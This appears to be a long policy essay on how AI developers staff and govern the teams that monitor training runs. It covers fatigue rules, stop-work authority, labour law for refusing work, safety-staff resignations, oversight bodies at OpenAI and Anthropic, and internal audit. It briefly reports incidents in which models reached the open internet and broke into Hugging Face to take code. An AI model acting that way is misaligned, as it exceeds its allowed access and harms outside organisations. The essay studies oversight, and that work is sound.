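The rule makes some exceptions for practical needs. A plant may leave handover time out of the count, so cutting a handover short gains it no working hours. A worker at home can give up to 30 minutes of unscheduled telephone help during a rest period, and the period still counts as rest. During the first 60 days of a reactor shutdown, planned or unplanned, the plant may give staff fewer days off, but the limits of 16, 26 and 72 hours still apply.

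Plants can waive those limits in exceptional cases. Under the eCFR, a supervisor must assess the worker face to face within the four hours before the extra work begins, and the plant must record its reasons for the waiver. In an example from the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*, four people need more than a day to repair important safety equipment. They work in pairs on successive 12-hour shifts, so two are always off duty even with a waiver, and each person is assessed again before every shift.

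These limits are compromises, and a 16-hour day can keep someone at work well past the point where Dawson and Reid measured impairment. A company should treat 16 hours as the most it may ask in an emergency and plan for much shorter days.

Software companies use a different system for engineers who sleep at home and answer urgent alerts. Google's *Being On-Call* limits them to 25% of their time on call. With two engineers on call at once in week-long turns, a team at one site needs at least eight people. For teams split between two sites, the chapter recommends six people at each, according to notes by umeshsingla (2019), *25% on-call rule, paging, actionable alerts*. If the sites are in distant time zones, they can hand over at the end of the day so that neither works through the night.

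Google also limits incidents. An engineer should handle no more than two in a 12-hour shift, because each takes about six hours, including repairs and a written review, according to *Being On-Call*, O'Reilly's edition of the same chapter. Most shifts should have none. Google based the six-hour figure on its own software failures, and an investigation into a model's behaviour can take far longer. The July response would have used up an engineer's whole allowance for a shift.

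Too many alerts can overwhelm even a rested team. Chemistry World reports that operators at another refinery, near Toledo, received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before a fatal fire in 2022, which delayed their response to the critical ones. Monitoring teams therefore need limits on how often they are paged as well as on their hours.

### How many people one post needs

A week has 168 hours, so covering one post at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or illness. The table also assumes that each person is away for eight weeks a year for leave, sickness and training, and that each of the three daily shift changes includes a half-hour overlap.

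| What the company covers | Hours to fill each week | Average hours per person | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post, no absences | 168 | 40 | 4.2 |
| One post, with absences | 168 | 33.8 | 5.0 |
| One post, with absences and overlap | 178.5 | 33.8 | 5.3 |
| Two posts, with absences and overlap | 357 | 33.8 | 10.5 |

A developer that wants both a security responder and an alignment researcher awake at all times therefore needs about 11 people. Overlap between shifts adds only 0.3 of a person per post, which is worthwhile if it prevents even a few misunderstandings. An on-call rota needs only eight people because they can sleep while on call, but it works only if they usually sleep through the night. If serious pages arrive most nights, they are in effect working a night shift, and the rota has too few people for that.

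Shortening shifts without hiring more staff can make care worse. In 2004, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reported that junior doctors in one hospital's intensive care units made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule with very long shifts than on one with shorter shifts. But in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), a larger trial in six children's intensive care units, Landrigan's team found that doctors made more serious errors on the shorter schedule, 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79 on the longer one. Doctors on the shorter schedule also had more patients each, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for that.

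The calculation also works only if staff can replace one another. If only two people understand how a particular model was trained, hiring nine more responders will not provide a rested expert at midnight. The company has to train others in advance or leave the work paused until those two have slept.

### What is known about hours at AI developers

Company statements contain very little about how long people on watch can be kept on duty. OpenAI's August plan for round-the-clock paging gives no shift lengths, rota size or rest period after a night's work. Digital Trends' *Tech giants are gaga over AI* notes that the company has recommended trials of a 32-hour week where AI reduces routine work, but that proposal is for employers in general and does not cover the hours of OpenAI's own responders.

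A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, who left in 2025, told the BBC they worked at least 70 hours a week and sometimes went in at weekends to check that nothing had broken. Workers also said that the push before a release at OpenAI or Anthropic could last several weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. Neither company answered the BBC's questions, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνολογικοι κολοσσοί λένε ότι τεχνητή νοημοσύνη σημαίνει λιγότερη δουλειά* (in Greek).

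One current and one former Meta employee said the company had abruptly moved colleagues to urgent AI projects, some of which involved night and weekend work. Amin Shali, formerly of Google, linked his overnight work to internal engineering problems that arose as the company shifted resources to AI. He told the BBC that he slept better after he left.

Several news outlets repeated these accounts in August 2026, but they all come from one BBC report with few, mostly anonymous sources. The accounts are reasonable evidence that some technical staff have worked weeks that would be illegal in a nuclear control room, but they don't show how common such weeks are. None is specifically about monitoring staff, so they also don't show whether the people who answer alerts work such weeks, and none measures burnout.

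That gap matters for the midnight decision because an engineer who has already worked 70 hours that week may be impaired at the start of the night, and a rule that counts only the hours since she arrived that morning would miss this. A developer could settle the question for its own staff by counting weekly hours and night pages, as nuclear plants must do when they review their work-hour controls each year.

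### A workable arrangement for the night

If the alert is still unexplained at the end of the team's shift, the default should be to pause the work, or keep it paused, until rested people can judge the alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule can start such a pause, but the pause also has to last overnight. If staff can lift it by explaining the alert before they go home, they will be tempted to stay late or settle for a weak explanation. The work should also stay paused if nobody has checked the explanation by the end of the shift.

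A developer can often afford to wait. At the $50,000 a day assumed in the earlier example, a ten-hour pause would cost about $21,000. If the alert has a 1% chance of being real, the pause is worthwhile when it would avoid a loss of more than about $2.1 million if the alert is real. The case for pausing is stronger if tired staff would otherwise decide whether to continue.

Before leaving, the outgoing team should write down what it knows. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* lists the parts of a medical handoff: how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of actions, what might happen next, and a restatement by the person taking over. A monitoring team could use the same order for a model. The outgoing team should also record the explanation it favours, the evidence against it and anything it has not checked, so that the next team doesn't treat the explanation as fact.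 The incoming lead should then restate the situation in her own words while the outgoing team is still there to correct her.

This record should stay open after the shift ends, and whoever answers the next related alert should have to read it, because signs of the same problem can appear weeks apart, as they did at OpenAI.

Someone who has slept and did not propose the first explanation should decide whether to restart. They need the authority to say no and enough technical knowledge to question the record. They can call one of the original engineers to ask about a fact, but if the call turns into another investigation, that engineer's rest period should start again.

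Some work must continue during a pause. If a model has already passed stolen passwords to an outside site, for example, someone has to work through the night to warn the owners and close the accounts. The team should plan for this as soon as the alert looks serious, while its members are still rested. If four people understand the problem, two should go home at once and come back 12 hours later to take over.

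## When an employee may refuse, stop the work or leave

In a hypothetical case, an engineer's team pauses a training run overnight because the model has reached the open internet and nobody knows how. In the morning, her manager decides the risk is acceptable and tells her to restart the run, although the alert is still open. She fears the model will attack other organisations' computers.

An employee with an unresolved safety concern can try to keep the run stopped for everyone, which would protect outsiders but requires authority over her colleagues' work. She can decline to restart it herself, but a colleague may do it a few minutes later and she may lose her job. Or she can resign, which nobody can prevent, but she then gives up her salary and her access to what the company knows.

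### Stopping the work for everyone

Offshore drilling has one of the clearest rules on stop-work authority. Under 30 CFR 250.1930 (eCFR), companies drilling in US federal waters must let all personnel stop work or decline a task when there is imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". The regulator added the rule in 2013, three years after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico.

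The rule covers death, serious physical harm and significant damage to the environment, so a worker may stop a job to protect people or coastline far from the rig. Anyone who receives a stop notice must obey it immediately. Work can resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority", whom the company must identify in advance, decides that the danger is over. The company must record that decision in writing.

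On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord or presses a button. A signal lights up and a team leader comes to help, but the line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point. If the worker and leader have solved the problem by then, the leader cancels the signal and the line doesn't stop. Workers can therefore call for help when they are unsure, without having to justify a stoppage.

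An AI developer could copy this method because a training run saves copies of the model at intervals. An engineer could call a reviewer, and the run would stop at the next saved copy unless the reviewer let it continue. This would work for doubts about what the model is learning, but it would be too slow if the model might be attacking someone.

OpenAI lets whoever responds to one of its most severe alerts end the experiment. That power doesn't obviously help the engineer, because the run has already stopped and her manager wants her to restart it. Under the offshore rule, her manager could order the restart only after the designated person had decided that the danger was over.

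### Why workers hold back

There is little good evidence on how often workers use stop-work authority, and some of it comes from firms that sell safety training. *Study Results for Stop Work Authority* (2011), a press release from the consultancy The RAD Group, describes a study focused on oil and gas and concludes that employers wrongly assume their staff know how to stop an unsafe job. In the study's published results, workers said they stepped in about two times in five when they saw something unsafe. That figure includes speaking informally to a colleague as well as formally stopping the job, and workers probably overstate how often they stepped in.

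Workers may hesitate to stop work because they doubt that the hazard is serious or that they have the authority to step in, according to Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*. If nobody else reacts, they may assume the others know something they don't. They may also worry about upsetting a colleague, and the article mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation. ISHN's *The stop work authority approach* adds that bystanders are less likely to act when a situation is hard to interpret.

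Most of these conditions are present when an alert is open at an AI developer. The hazard is ambiguous, colleagues are still working, and the engineer may assume the security team has information she lacks.

A group can also explain away a warning. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, had a stop-work policy in 2010. Hours before the explosion that year, the crew ran a pressure test whose readings indicated that the well was not sealed. They accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings and continued the job.

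Yet workers in some places often stop work. An offshore operator told a Canadian parliamentary committee that many stops happened because someone was unclear about the task or the coordination, according to openparliament.ca. Operators at a water utility also stopped often and considered it routine, according to researchers who observed them. But a speaker at a workshop held by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called oil workers in the Gulf of Mexico "very compliant" and said they tended not to question authority.

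These accounts are consistent if workers find it easy to pause when something is confusing but hard to contradict a supervisor. The engineer would have to contradict her supervisor to stop a run, so a policy that gives her the power to do so may not be enough to make her use it.

### What US safety law protects

Federal safety law will probably not protect an engineer in the United States who simply refuses to work. *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act* (2019) (29 CFR 1977.12), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives employees no general right to walk off the job over unsafe conditions. It makes a narrow exception for a worker who would otherwise have to risk death or serious injury.

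OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, a guide from the federal workplace safety regulator, lists the conditions for refusing work. The worker must genuinely believe that there is an imminent danger, and a reasonable person must agree. There must be too little time for an inspection, and where possible the worker must already have asked the employer to remove the danger. In a letter to a complainant, OSHA (1983) stressed that all the conditions must be met. A worker who suffers retaliation has only 30 days to complain.

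The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this exception in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Maintenance workers at an Ohio factory had to clear fallen parts from a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. Several had fallen partly through it, and in June 1974 one fell to his death. Twelve days later, a foreman ordered Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell to work on an old section of the screen. Both had complained to managers, and Deemer had contacted OSHA the day before. When they refused, the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and gave them written reprimands.

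The Court unanimously upheld the regulation protecting such refusals. The regulation does not require employers to pay for work that people refuse to do, and it does not let workers order an employer to fix the hazard. The two men avoided the screen by refusing to work on it, but their refusal did not make the screen safe for anyone else. OSHA had cited the company over the death, but a review commission took nearly five years to uphold the citation and then allowed six more months for repairs.

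The engineer would fail OSHA's test because restarting a run from her desk does not expose her to injury. The regulation requires an imminent danger and a hazard at the workplace, so she would also fail if she argued that a sufficiently dangerous model threatens everyone, including her. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has said he sees a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade, The Irish Times reports, but a risk spread over ten years is not imminent.

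Other US laws would do little to protect the engineer if she refused. Most private employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, employees can sue if their employer dismissed them for refusing to break the law, but restarting a run while an alert is open is not normally illegal. Whistleblower laws may protect her if she reports the danger, but reporting it is different from refusing to work.

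### Refusing together

US law gives more protection to employees who refuse work as a group. Under the National Labor Relations Act, most private-sector employees may act together for "mutual aid or protection", even without a union. Open Casebook explains that this covers refusing to work as well as complaining.

In *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of seven machinists in Baltimore who went home because their workshop was bitterly cold. The main furnace had broken, and the temperature outside had fallen to 11°F (−12°C). The company's president dismissed them for leaving without permission. The Court held that the National Labor Relations Act protected the walkout, even though the men had made no specific demand and the company was already trying to repair the furnace. It also held that a labour dispute could exist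 whether or not the walkout was reasonable.

This would greatly help a group of engineers, because they would not have to prove that the alert was real. But their dispute must concern employees' own terms or conditions of work. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, declined to protect nursing-home employees who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because their concern was for the residents. Engineers worried about what a model may do to strangers are closer to the nursing-home employees than to the machinists.

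The Act also excludes supervisors, who may include the senior engineers with the most influence over a run. The Board generally does not protect employees who stay on the job but refuse part of their work, so a walkout may be legally safer than declining a single restart. The engineers would have a stronger claim if they were also protesting their own working conditions, such as an order to watch the run after a sleepless night.

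### British law and danger to the public

An engineer in London would have a better chance of protection. Under section 44 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, an employer may not penalise a worker for taking "appropriate steps" to protect "himself or herself or other persons" from a danger that the worker reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. An amending order, *Protection from Detriment in Health and Safety Cases* (2021), extended this protection from employees to a wider group of workers. Section 100 gives employees similar protection against dismissal, starting on their first day in the job.

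*Harvest Press Limited v McCaffrey*, a note by the law firm Thompsons, describes a 1999 ruling about a chef named Masiak, who had refused to cook partly defrosted chicken that he thought could harm customers. His employer argued that the law covered danger only to fellow employees. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed, ruling that the law's phrase "other persons" includes the public. It sent the case back for a new hearing without deciding whether Masiak should win.

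In a later case, a chef refused to mop a floor where he said electric wires were hanging out of the wall. A manager investigated, accepted a colleague's statement that the area was safe, and dismissed him. The appeal tribunal ruled in 2011 that the employer's disagreement about the danger was irrelevant, according to Employment Cases Update's *Oudahar v Esporta Group Ltd*. The test is whether the worker's belief was reasonable and the steps he took were appropriate. The engineer could therefore win even if her manager sincerely thought the model was safe.

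The employee would have a good case if the alert showed that the model had probed a hospital's network that night. A general fear of advanced AI would not be enough. A fear that the model might steal code, as OpenAI's models did from Hugging Face, probably would not be enough either, because these sections concern health and safety. An employer can defend a dismissal by showing that the employee acted so negligently that a reasonable employer might have dismissed her. Both rulings are about kitchens, so it is hard to predict how a tribunal would treat a case about a training run.

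US law favours workers who refuse together, but acting as a group may weaken a British employee's claim. In *Balfour Kilpatrick Ltd v Acheson* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that industrial action was not a reasonable means of raising a safety concern.

The European directive behind the British provisions also covers danger to other people. Employers must ensure that workers can take appropriate steps when the danger is serious and imminent and they cannot contact their immediate superior. That could matter to an on-call responder who cannot reach their manager at night.

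The *Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (1981), or Convention 155, from the United Nations' labour agency, the ILO, is narrower. It protects a worker who leaves a situation that seriously threatens "his life or health". The employer cannot require workers to return while that danger continues. The convention binds only countries that have ratified it, which the United States has not.

| Rule | Whose safety counts | What workers may do | The engineer's chances |
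|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore drilling rule | Anyone's, and the environment | Stop the job or decline a task | Good if serious physical harm is imminent, but the rule does not cover AI |
| US safety law | The worker's own | Decline the task | Poor |
| US labour law | Employees' own conditions must be in dispute | Refuse together | Poor, unless her group also has a complaint about its own conditions |
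| UK Employment Rights Act | The worker's or anyone else's | Leave or take appropriate steps | Fair if serious physical harm is imminent |
| ILO Convention 155 | The worker's own | Leave the dangerous situation | Poor |

A developer could give its staff more protection than the law does. OSHA advises workers to ask their employer to correct a hazard or assign them other work. A developer could promise to grant requests for other work without penalty. It could also require someone with no stake in the schedule to answer the employee's objection before anyone restarts the run. Otherwise, it could reassign the employee and continue the run without addressing the objection.

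### Resigning as the fallback

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

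When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "gambling with our lives". He told The New York Times that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had increased his concern that companies could not control the models they were building. He also called his decision "mostly a gradual emotional thing". David Robinson left OpenAI within about a month of Coxon's departure and called its risk culture inadequate, according to Mediafax (in Romanian).

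None of the three publicly said they left because of a single order about a single run. They had lost confidence in how their employers set priorities or handled risk, so a right to decline one task might not have kept any of them. Several workers at leading AI companies have questioned how seriously management takes safety, according to Mint's summary of Axios' reporting.

### Staying to influence or leaving to warn

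In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about quality are often the first to leave. If the most worried engineers resign, their colleagues may be less likely to object to the next restart.

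One reason to stay is that an employee sees alerts and test results that outsiders may never hear about, and she can influence a decision before it does any harm.

Staying can also fail. Hirschman, writing about American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War, described how a government can turn a dissenter into its official critic. The dissenter's colleagues learn to expect his objections and stop taking them seriously, while he tells himself that he is doing some good. A safety researcher whose managers always listen politely but never change anything may be in the same position.

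An employee who resigns gives up a lot, which makes their warning more believable. Resigning can also encourage those who stay to speak out. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind spoke publicly about their fears or called for a slowdown while keeping their jobs. One Anthropic employee wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Amodei published an essay urging slower development four days after the resignation, and members of Congress called for investigations. But AI staff had been discussing the same fears since July, so it is unclear how much of this Coxon's resignation caused.

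Someone who resigns also loses any say over the next restart. Whether to resign depends mainly on whether managers still change their decisions when staff object. The engineer has good reason to stay if her last objection led to a better safeguard. She has less reason if nobody has answered her last five, because the company then benefits from her reputation without taking her advice. Hirschman thought that a threat to leave could make objections more effective, but it will do so only if managers believe her and would find her hard to replace.

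### The staff letter and the coalition

Employees can also pressure a company together without refusing work or leaving. In July 2026, AI staff issued an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei gave his September essay a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, although that doesn't establish that the letter influenced him. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so it is weaker evidence of how strongly someone feels. By September, some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the letters they had signed.

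The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which Pamela Mishkin announced that month, has the more specific aim of helping workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Staff can check whether a company has kept a particular promise much more easily than whether it is moving too fast. For example, if OpenAI restarted a run without the safety documentation it says developers should produce, its employees could identify what was missing.

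Organising across companies could also weaken the argument that a careful developer will fall behind. If staff at several developers won the same restart rule, each company would lose less by accepting it. Executives may find it harder than staff to coordinate, because the companies fear antitrust trouble if they agree on a pause. Neither the letter nor the coalition is publicly known to have stopped a training run.

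### Whether one employee could hold up costly work

One mistaken or hostile employee could use stop-work authority to halt expensive work without good reason. The risk is probably greater at an AI developer than on an oil rig, because few drillers think drilling should stop, while some AI researchers want to pause all training of more powerful models. One of them could find a reason to stop every training run.

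The cost of needless stops depends on how long each one lasts and how expensive the run is. At the $50,000 a day assumed earlier, an hour's pause costs about $2,100, so 100 needless one-hour stops in a year would waste about $210,000. A single justified stop could easily save more than that. On a run costing $5 million a day, the same 100 stops would waste about $21 million, which gives the company a stronger reason to limit employees' power to stop the work.

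A company can guard against abuse of the power to stop a run without abolishing that power. It could adopt the one-hour limit that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, require the employee to name the specific event that worried her, and require new evidence before she stops the same run again. It could discipline someone who invented a reason but not someone who was honestly mistaken. Safety+Health recommends investigating every stop, which would also show whether anyone was abusing the power.

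The reports from physical industries suggest that workers staying silent is a bigger problem than workers stopping needlessly, though not everywhere. A speaker at the National Academies workshop complained that workers who lacked confidence tended to stop and call the office when they saw a problem, and he wanted employers to train them better.

A right to decline a task is harder to abuse than a right to stop the work, because the company can ask someone else to do the task. If several qualified engineers refuse to restart the run, their manager has good reason to look at the alert again.

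## Who the monitoring team answers to

When several engineers refuse to restart a run, the manager who must review the alert again may be the one who promised to finish on time. She needs a second opinion from people whose jobs and budgets do not depend on her. The monitoring team can give her one only if the executives above it will listen when it says the work should stop, or if it can bypass them.

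### Five tests of independence

Whoever appoints and dismisses the team's head has the most direct influence over it, because an executive who dislikes the head's advice can replace them with someone more agreeable. Whoever sets the budget can also weaken the team without overruling it, by leaving it short of reviewers or computing power.

The other tests concern what the team can do. It needs to see raw records, such as transcripts and closed alerts, because a team that sees only summaries depends on whoever wrote them. It may be able to block work or only to advise on it. It may also be able to go to the board of directors without its managers' permission, which matters most when the concern is about those managers.

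A team can partly make up for failing one test by passing another. An adviser who can't stop a launch still has influence if the board will hear her objection beforehand. Passing all five tests would make it harder for someone with a stake in the team's conclusion about an alert to change it, though the conclusion could still be wrong.

### The bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's two oversight bodies are the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, and the Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of its safety framework, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

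The Anthropic entries in the table are based on the company's 2025 policy and its 2023 description of the trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so some details may have changed.

| Test | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The chief executive or a delegate | The Foundation's board | The company | Serving trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
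| Who sets the budget | The chief executive or a delegate | No separate budget announced | The officer oversees resources for the policy | Trustees have no stake in the company |
| What it may see | Test results and safeguard reports, and it can ask for more | Leaders' briefings, and it can demand reports | Test results, safeguard reports and staff complaints | Test results and the decisions based on them |
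| Block or advise | Advises | Can delay a launch, along with the full board | Approves decisions jointly with the chief executive | Cannot stop a run, but elects directors |
| Route to the board | None of its own in the published rules | Is part of the board | Must report serious violations to the board | Elects directors |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does badly on most of the tests. In an appendix to its 2025 framework, OpenAI lets its leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone he designates, choose the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. That person also makes the final decision on every launch and can make it without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster", as OpenAI put it. The group's strongest power is that it can ask for deeper tests and outside opinions before it makes a recommendation.

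The board's committee is more independent than it was at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May, Sam Altman was one of the four directors leading it, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. Four months later the board removed him and made Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, the chair. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says the committee, along with the full board, can delay a launch until the company deals with safety concerns.

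The committee still relies heavily on managers for information, because company leaders brief it on test results. It also has regular contact with "representatives" of the safety and security teams, but OpenAI did not say who chooses them. If the head of safety does, an engineer who disagrees with the head may never meet a director. Kolter can also get information from the operating company's board meetings, which an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general gave him the right to observe.

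In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation confirmed that Paul Christiano had joined its board and the committee, and that he would be a non-voting observer on the operating company's board. Christiano knows the technical work well, having led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He also advises the US government body that tests AI models, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

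In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He doubted that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. A director with those views is unlikely to accept a weak briefing, though one expert on a part-time committee can't read the logs himself. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify, and wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising its practices by joining.

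Anthropic's 2025 policy did not explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, so the officer's joint approval may not amount to a veto. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who also leads the company's scientific work, took the post in 2024. He has the standing to object but also strong reasons to want the research to succeed. Linda Ham faced a similar conflict during Columbia's flight.

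The trust is further from daily work. It could eventually replace directors who ignored a danger, which would be too slow to help someone responding to an incident but may affect how directors behave over several years. Its independence is also limited, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In their 2025 frameworks, three other large developers also left these decisions mainly to managers. Google DeepMind's internal councils approve the response when a model nears a dangerous capability. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads one of them, and the chief operating officer co-chairs another. At Meta, a leadership team decides whether to approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. xAI planned to name "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular danger.

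These arrangements make it clearer whom to blame after a failure, but they do less to help someone who thinks the responsible executive is wrong. METR lists accountability as a common element of developers' safety policies, by which it means that a company intends to have internal and external oversight. That is much easier to meet than the five tests, since a council of executives who all report to the chief executive could count as internal oversight.

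### OpenAI's reorganisations

Formal powers matter less if the people who hold them keep changing, and OpenAI has reorganised its safety work every year since 2024. It first closed the Superalignment team, which Jan Leike led with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever until both left in May 2024. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites Fortune's report that the team never got what it was promised, so it was failing the budget test well before OpenAI closed it.

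OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, began with the company's first safety framework in December 2023. The framework also set up the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The Preparedness team lost its first head, Aleksander Mądry, within a year. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company had moved him to another research role.

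In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 at the company who had been working on the safety of very advanced AI. He thought they were giving up one by one rather than leaving together. That October OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team after its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over Preparedness from Mądry, stepped down in spring 2025 and became an "intern" on a healthcare project at OpenAI. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had described a single team for identifying, forecasting and measuring catastrophic risks.

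The company disbanded another team in February 2026. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that the team's members had moved to other roles and that its leader had become "chief futurist". The leader had left OpenAI by August. Also in February, the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness.

In July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as well. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* (in Turkish), OpenAI put the safety department under Mia Glaese, a vice president whose job now covered research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke, at first as interim head.

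### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Senior staff in other teams had taken over the team's subjects, such as biological risk and hacking. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and added that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

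OpenAI denied it the next day. A spokesperson told several outlets that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its first version and said it understood the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added OpenAI's reply.

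The two accounts differ mainly on whether a distinct team still exists. Both say that separate specialists lead separate subjects, and OpenAI's statement names nobody between them and the head of safety. Even in OpenAI's account, the team had lost its third head in under three years, which is a poor result on the first test whatever the reasons.

### Spread through the company, or without an advocate

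One reading of these changes is that safety became part of everyone's work. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued in July that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier, while the company was still designing models and products. An adviser who helps plan a model's training can prevent a problem instead of finding it two weeks before launch, when they can do little except object.

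OpenAI's next actions give this reading some support. In August it held back work that fell short of its new security standard, and Glaese told reporters that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A month later, Jain publicly defended shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Monitoring also improved. When a model reached the internet in September, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

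The other reading is that the company lost people whose main job was to argue for caution. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". Another recalled that safety procedures were so scattered that staff could not tell what the company had promised or who was carrying it out. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

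Splitting the work by subject can hide the total risk, even if every specialist does well. For example, if a company's limit for a launch were a 10% chance of serious failure, three leaders who each found a 5% chance in their own area could all approve it. But if the three risks were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 14%. Somebody has to be responsible for combining the risks, and at OpenAI that now seems to be Jain's job or the Safety Advisory Group's.

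The events of autumn 2026 count against the claim that safety staff had lost their influence. But they came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, so they are weak evidence of how the merged department will behave once executives stop worrying, when an independent advocate is most useful. The rules may also change, since OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November OpenAI still described the same advisory group and board committee.

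### The three lines model

Many banks and other large companies combine both approaches in the three lines model. The first line is the people who do the work and their managers, who stay responsible for the risks they create. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who set limits and monitor whether the others keep to them. The third line is internal auditors, who check everyone else and report to the board rather than to the executives they examine.

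At an AI developer, the engineers running a model would belong to the first line and the monitoring team to the second. The third line, internal audit, is the least developed in the published safety frameworks. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett described how AI companies could use this three-line structure. His *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) argues that directors often know less about risk than the managers who brief them, and that a permanent audit team could give them a more accurate picture. The team could also receive complaints from staff who don't trust their managers.

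Auditors review how decisions are made and don't answer live alerts, so they would not have decided whether to stop OpenAI's test on 27 June. But if an auditor had earlier taken 20 recently closed alerts and asked what the responders knew when they closed each one, she might have found the gap between the security and alignment teams and told the board about it. The same method would show whether staff follow the 30-minute rule and whether an AI reviewer is discarding real alerts.

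### What internal auditors would need to see

A December 2025 paper on internal audit at frontier AI developers examines four choices a company must make: what the auditors cover, whether they are employees or outsiders, how often they report, and how much sensitive information they see. Each choice involves a trade-off, and access to information is the hardest.

To check a monitoring team properly, auditors need transcripts, alert logs, the reasons staff gave for closing alerts, and the record of who approved each restart. Some of this material would help a thief or a rival, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A company can reduce this risk by having auditors read the most sensitive records on its premises. Auditors rarely need a copy of the model. But managers who decide which records are too sensitive to share can limit what the auditors find.

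Employees know the systems and can ask a colleague what a log entry means, but the company pays them. Outside auditors have less reason to fear the chief executive, but they have more to learn about the systems. A mixed team has some of each advantage but requires giving more people access. Audit frequency involves a similar tradeoff. An annual audit may describe a monitoring system that no longer exists, while auditors who report every week take up the time of the responders they are checking.

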